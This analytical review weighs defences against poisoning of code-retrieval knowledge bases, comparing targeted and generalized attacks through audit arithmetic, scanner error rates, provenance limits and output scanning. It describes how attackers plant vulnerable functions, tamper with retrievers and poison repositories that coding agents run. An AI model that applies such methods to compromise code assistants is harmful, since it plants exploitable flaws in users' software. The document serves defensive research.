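On CyberSecEval, Gadey, Tohn and colleagues report that 79.45 per cent of SEEK's programs pass the checker, compared with 79.40 per cent of CodeGuarder's. But the SEEK figure weights every task equally, while the CodeGuarder figure weights every language equally. CodeGuarder leads under either weighting, by 80.29 to 79.45 when tasks count equally and by 79.40 to 79.15 (calculated) when languages do. CodeGuarder achieved these scores with Mistral-7B, a much smaller model than any used to test SEEK.

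SEEK's checks should remove many careless or confusing entries, but a deliberate attack would be harder to catch. False advice can concern the right weakness and describe a clear change to the code, and so pass a relevance check. The *SEEK* threat model excludes poisoning of the language model and does not mention poisoning of the advice. Testing each recommended fix against the original flaw before adding it to the knowledge base would be a more direct defence, although many of the functions would be difficult to run on their own.

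## Whether generalized poisoning is harder to defend against

CodeGuarder raised the security rate by 31.53 per cent under targeted poisoning and 21.91 per cent under generalized poisoning. The smaller gain does not by itself show that generalized poisoning is harder to defend against, because both percentages are relative to the undefended rate, and a defence has less to repair after an attack that did little damage.

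| | Targeted | Generalized |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in security rate caused by the attack, no defence (points) | 10.27 | 0.79 |
| Rise in security rate with CodeGuarder (points) | 15.95 | 13.15 |
| Reduction in insecure programs (%) | 33.2 | 33.3 |
| Final security rate (%) | 66.52 | 73.20 |

The third row averages Lin and colleagues' figures for four languages. CodeGuarder removed about a third of the insecure programs under either attack and 30.8 per cent with a clean store, so it worked about equally well in all three cases. With CodeGuarder, the security rate was nearly 7 points higher under generalized poisoning than under targeted poisoning, and practically the same as with a clean store (73.08 per cent).

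The results were similar for C#, JavaScript, PHP and Rust, which the security knowledge base did not cover. Without CodeGuarder, the average security rate was 55.36 per cent with a clean store and 57.76 per cent under generalized poisoning, so the attack did not lower the rate. With CodeGuarder, the rate was 65.56 per cent under generalized poisoning and 52.12 per cent under targeted poisoning.

Lin and colleagues call the generalized setting "stricter", which could also mislead readers. They mean that it restricts the attacker, who cannot see the requests. They don't claim that it is a harder test for the defence.

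These results also don't show that generalized poisoning is easier to defend against. The two attackers had different budgets, and the generalized attacker's code fitted the requests less well. A fair test would adjust the budgets until both attacks did equal damage without a defence, then compare the damage that remained when the defence was added. It would also track individual requests, because an average hides programs that the defence made worse. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026), a paper on question-answering systems, does this by saving four matched answers for each query, so researchers can distinguish the errors a defence prevents from those it introduces.

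### Reasons to expect a harder defence

An attack can also be harder to defend against because its entries are difficult to find, nobody knows which topics to guard, or removing every entry takes more work. The damage remaining in one test is a poor measure of these difficulties.

Keeping requests private, for instance by restricting access to requirements and code reviews, helps only against targeted attackers. Even then, the protection is limited, because the attacker in *CodePoisonRAG* had to guess only the task, not the wording of the request.

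Generalized poisoning also makes it harder to concentrate checks on a few sensitive topics. A company worried about targeted poisoning could carefully review the stored functions for logins, payments and file uploads. A generalized attacker plants code across the whole store, so a flaw might enter through a logging function that the company did not review.

Defenders could instead concentrate on certain kinds of flaw. In the 2025 poisoning study, Lin and colleagues suggest checking the knowledge base for weaknesses that often carry over into generated code, such as cross-site request forgery. Their dataset contains 236 CWE types, so a list of ten or twenty would leave most types unchecked, but it could still cover many of the common flaws. A company could also skip flaws that cannot occur in the software it writes. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* gives some support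 for this, because insecure neighbouring applications had little effect on new code when their kinds of flaw did not apply to the task.

Planted entries can look like ordinary careless code. If four in five Java samples that use random numbers in a popular dataset rely on weak generators, one more will not stand out. The same applies to targeted poisoning with existing vulnerable functions. Both attackers in the 2025 study chose entries from the same collection, so a single generalized entry was no harder to recognise than a targeted one.

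Planted entries may be easier to recognise when the attack is targeted. *Divide and Doubt* (2026) describes two defences for text retrieval, TrustRAG and RAGDefender, that look for suspicious clusters of similar passages. A targeted attacker who plants five versions of an unsafe login function might create such a cluster, while a generalized attacker who plants one flawed version of each common function probably would not. However, these filters might work poorly on code because a knowledge base can contain many harmless near-copies of the same function.

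### Does a larger attack give itself away?

Lin and colleagues take the opposite view in the 2025 study. They argue that hiding developers' intentions makes poisoning easier to detect because the generalized attacker plants far more entries in one store, but they did not run a detector on either attack.

Li and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that larger attacks are easier to detect. They report that ten planted functions were too few for the detectors they tested to identify reliably, whichever backdoor attack they used. They then planted more functions for two older attacks until those attacks worked about as well as their own. With more functions planted, KillBadCode, which looks for words that seem out of place, flagged all of them for the target words "file" and "get", and 69 per cent for "given". But the older attacks put conspicuous markers in their code, which ordinary vulnerable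 functions lack, so KillBadCode might not find such functions however many there are.

A generalized attacker also may not need thousands of entries. When Li and colleagues tampered with the retriever and assumed the attacker could see the store, a single planted function reached the top ten results for 18.8 per cent of requests containing "file", and a hundred functions did so for 92.3 per cent. *Divide and Doubt* describes a text-retrieval attack called LIAR that optimizes passages without tying them to particular queries. If such methods worked on code with an ordinary retriever, an attacker could reach many requests with few entries, which would remove the main reason to expect generalized poisoning to be easier to detect.

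### An audit with a perfect reviewer

Suppose a reviewer recognises every planted entry and never mistakes a clean one for a planted one. If the store has $N$ entries, $K$ of them planted, and the reviewer reads $n$ at random, the chance of finding at least one planted entry is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{N-K}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}} \approx 1 - \left(1 - \frac{K}{N}\right)^n.$$

The approximation works well when the sample is a small part of the store. The table shows values for four attacks, all calculated with the exact formula.

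| Attack | Planted entries | Entries in store | Chance with 20 read | Chance with 100 read | Entries to read for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, one request | 1 | 12,054 | 0.2% | 0.8% | 11,452 |
| *CodePoisonRAG*, 85 tasks | 85 | 12,138 | 13% | 51% | About 420 |
| Generalized, 20% | 2,410 | 14,463 | 97% | Almost 100% | 17 |
| Tampered retriever | 10 | 22,186 | 0.9% | 4.4% | About 5,700 |

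A reviewer could find signs of the clustering attack in a morning. In *CodePoisonRAG*, a reviewer who read 100 entries would have about an even chance of finding a poisoned one, but would almost certainly miss a single planted entry.

The difference comes from the number of entries, not from what the attacker knows about the requests. The attacker with the tampered retriever doesn't need to predict individual requests either, yet an audit would probably miss all ten functions. A targeted attacker who planted entries for thousands of requests in one store would be easy to discover. The clustering attack is therefore easier to detect than targeted poisoning at the budgets tested, but not every generalized attack is.

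### Removing every planted entry

A reviewer who finds one planted entry learns that the store is poisoned, but not where the other 2,409 are. If the reviewer read a randomly chosen half of the store and deleted every planted entry found, about 1,205 would remain. The yield measured with JINA was 0.45 requests per planted entry, and at that rate the remaining entries would still reach about 540 of the 12,053 requests.

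The reviewer would have to read all but six of the 14,463 entries to expect fewer than one planted entry to remain. With the 85 planted entries in *CodePoisonRAG*, they could leave 142 of the 12,138 unread. Removing all the planted entries by random reading therefore means checking almost the whole base after either attack, even though the generalized attack is much easier to notice.

The best argument that generalized poisoning is harder to defend against is that it leaves no topic clearly safe. After a targeted attack, a company can sometimes narrow its initial review. If it has good reason to think the attacker was interested only in its login code, it can first check the functions that a login request might retrieve. This approach depends on guessing the attacker's aim correctly.

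Tracing vulnerable output to its source can also help more after a small attack than after a large one. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) describes RAGForensics, a tool for finding the texts responsible for an incident and cleaning up afterwards. If the attacker planted one function, tracing one bad program to it could solve the problem. After the clustering attack, tracing one bad program might remove only one function of 2,410, and developers would have to notice many more bad programs before tracing cleared the store.

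### What an imperfect scanner would find

A real scanner misses flawed functions and flags clean ones. Across all four languages, the 2025 study's language-model judge detected about 74 per cent of the flawed functions and wrongly flagged about 14 per cent of the repaired ones (calculated). The table shows how a scanner with these rates would perform on a store that originally held 12,053 clean functions.

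| Planted entries | Planted entries flagged | Planted entries missed | Clean entries flagged | Planted share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 63 | 22 | About 1,720 | 4% |
| 2,410 | 1,790 | 620 | About 1,720 | 51% |

Anyone checking the flagged functions by hand would have to read about two for each planted one after the generalized attack, and about 28 after *CodePoisonRAG*.

False alarms would also make small audits much less useful. In a sample of 20 functions, the scanner would flag about three on average if the store were clean and five if it contained the 2,410 planted entries. Such a small difference could easily be chance. Scanning the whole store would produce roughly 3,500 flags with the planted entries and 1,700 without them. Maintainers should notice that difference if they know the usual false-alarm rate. The *CodePoisonRAG* entries would add only 63 flags to about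 1,720, an increase the maintainers might not notice.

Deleting everything the scanner flagged would leave 620 entries from the generalized attack. At the same yield as before, the poisoned share would fall from 9 to about 2 per cent, but the store would lose one clean function in seven. Against a targeted attack, the result would depend heavily on how many poisoned entries there were for each request. With one per request, the scanner would miss about a quarter of the entries. With five, it would catch all five for only a little over a fifth of requests, if its errors were independent. The entries it missed might match the request less well, in which case the attack would still lose some of its effect.

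These estimates are probably optimistic, because a scanner checking a new submission would not have the patch and flaw description that the researchers gave the judge.

### Scanning entries before they join the store

Scanning code as it enters the knowledge base stops some poisoned code before any developer can retrieve it. If the scanner examines one function at a time, its error rate should depend on the code, not on whether the attacker targeted one request or thousands. But a large attack gives the scanner many more chances to detect it. A batch of 2,410 flawed functions should produce many flags, while an attack that adds only one function escapes the scanner entirely if that function passes.

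A simpler check might stop the attacks in the 2025 study. Both attackers planted known vulnerable functions from a public dataset, so a maintainer could compare new entries with that dataset and reject any that exactly match a flawed version. Attackers could rename variables or rearrange the code, so the comparison would need to allow for such changes while still distinguishing the flawed version from a repair that may differ by one line. The check would not recognise newly introduced flaws like those in *CodePoisonRAG*. None of these studies tests this defence.

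A filter developed for text may work well on one collection and poorly on another. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) tested a filter that flags text with unusual perplexity. It missed all of the original PoisonedRAG passages that answered general-knowledge questions, but only 6.2 per cent of passages generated from the same attack's template for a medical collection. The paper attributes the difference to the collection and to the model that generated the text. Results might differ again for working code, and its perplexity is a poor indicator of whether it checks user input.

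Combining several defences may help. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) describes RAG Security Bench, which tested 13 poisoning methods and seven defences on five datasets. Combined defences worked better than single ones but still left some risk. *Semantic Chameleon* also reports that RAGuard, which uses perplexity filtering, had limited success on technical collections. Those comparisons concern text, so they do not show whether a code scanner would work better against targeted or generalized poisoning.

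### Checking where entries come from

Provenance rules restrict which sources can supply a knowledge base and record who contributed each entry. They could stop either attack if the attacker had no access to an approved source. *CodePoisonRAG* does not test any such restriction.

Limits on individual contributors would hinder the clustering attack more. Suppose no contributor could supply more than 1 per cent of the original store, or 120 functions. A generalized attacker would need at least 21 accounts to add 2,410 functions, while one account could supply all 85 entries from *CodePoisonRAG*. The limit would make the attack harder but not impossible, since an attacker could create more accounts or take over a trusted project. It would also be useless if the maintainer treated a large imported dataset as one trusted contributor.

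Provenance records could make the clean-up much easier. After finding one planted function, the maintainers could remove everything from the same account or import and review it later. This would be especially useful after a generalized attack, because the planted functions might have nothing in common except their source. The records would help less if the attacker had spread the functions across many projects. Restoring a copy of the store from before the attack would avoid that problem, but only if the maintainers knew when the attack began.

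### Varying the retrieved example

Lin and colleagues did not test their proposal in the 2025 study to replace the top result with the second or a random close match. But their experiments with one and three retrieved examples make it possible to estimate how often the alternatives would be poisoned. If $V_1$ is the poisoned share with one example and $V_3$ the share with three, the average share in second and third place is

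$$\frac{3V_3 - V_1}{2}.$$

| Attack | Retriever | Top result poisoned (%) | Second and third poisoned, average (%) | Random choice among three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, five entries per request | JINA | 41 | 46 | 44 |
| Targeted, five entries per request | BM25 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| Generalized, 60% | JINA | 27 | 39 | 35 |
| Generalized, 60% | BM25 | 17 | 25 | 22 |

Choosing at random would have retrieved poisoned code more often in every case. With JINA, the rate would have risen by 3 points under targeted poisoning and 8 points under generalized poisoning. This is the clearest evidence that one of these defences would do worse against the generalized attack, but it is an estimate at two particular budgets.

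Random choice works better if the attacker has planted only one entry for a request, because even an entry that always reached the top three would be selected only a third of the time. *CodePoisonRAG* put all three examples into the prompt. Choosing one at random would have left out the entry planted for that task in two-thirds of cases on average, although an entry planted for another task might sometimes have been chosen instead. The model would also get a less suitable example more often.

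Rewording the text used for retrieval is another way to vary the results. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) found that paraphrasing worked well against passages optimized with a retriever's gradients but failed against natural-looking ones. The ordinary-looking functions in *CodePoisonRAG* likewise survived reworded requests. Entries optimized to match many requests might depend more on exact wording. If so, rewording could work better against a highly optimized generalized attack than against a well-made targeted entry, but nobody appears to have tested this on code.

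### Scanning the generated code

A scanner that checks the model's output does not need to find the planted entries or know how the attacker chose them. An SQL injection flaw is equally visible whether it came from a targeted entry, a generalized one or an honest mistake. Of the defences considered here, output scanning should depend least on the type of attack.

The choice of scanner affects both how much vulnerable code a company catches and how often it interrupts developers over safe code. Li and colleagues also ran Bandit, a widely used rule-based scanner for Python, on the 100 programs they used to check their language-model judge. Bandit caught 11 of the 52 vulnerable programs, compared with the judge's 37, but it wrongly flagged three safe programs, compared with the judge's 11. These counts are calculated from the published rates.

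Current frontier models can recognise many of the flaws they copy. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, agents using Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GLM 5.3 reviewed their own vulnerable C and C++ code and identified the flaw in an average of 69.9 per cent of cases. They reviewed only vulnerable programs, so the result doesn't show how often they would raise false alarms. A separate review after the code is written still looks worthwhile, because warning the agents beforehand did not stop them from copying flaws.

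The same paper checked the agents' work by running attacks against it. A successful attack is much stronger evidence of a flaw than a language model's assessment, but a program that withstands the attacks may still have flaws the tests don't cover. These tests also take time to prepare, so companies would probably use them mainly for their riskiest functions.

Scanning finished code can come too late if an agent runs poisoned material while it works. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) tested poisoned repositories on several coding agents. The attacks succeeded most often with Codex running GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and least often with Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6. For every combination of agent and model, attacks succeeded more often when the user asked the agent to run tests than to prepare the environment.

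Neither of these papers on current agents compares targeted and generalized poisoning of a retrieval store. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* says that deliberate poisoning would exploit the same tendency to copy existing code, but does not study such poisoning. As of early October 2026, no published study appears to have tested both attacks on a current frontier model with the same defence and comparable budgets.
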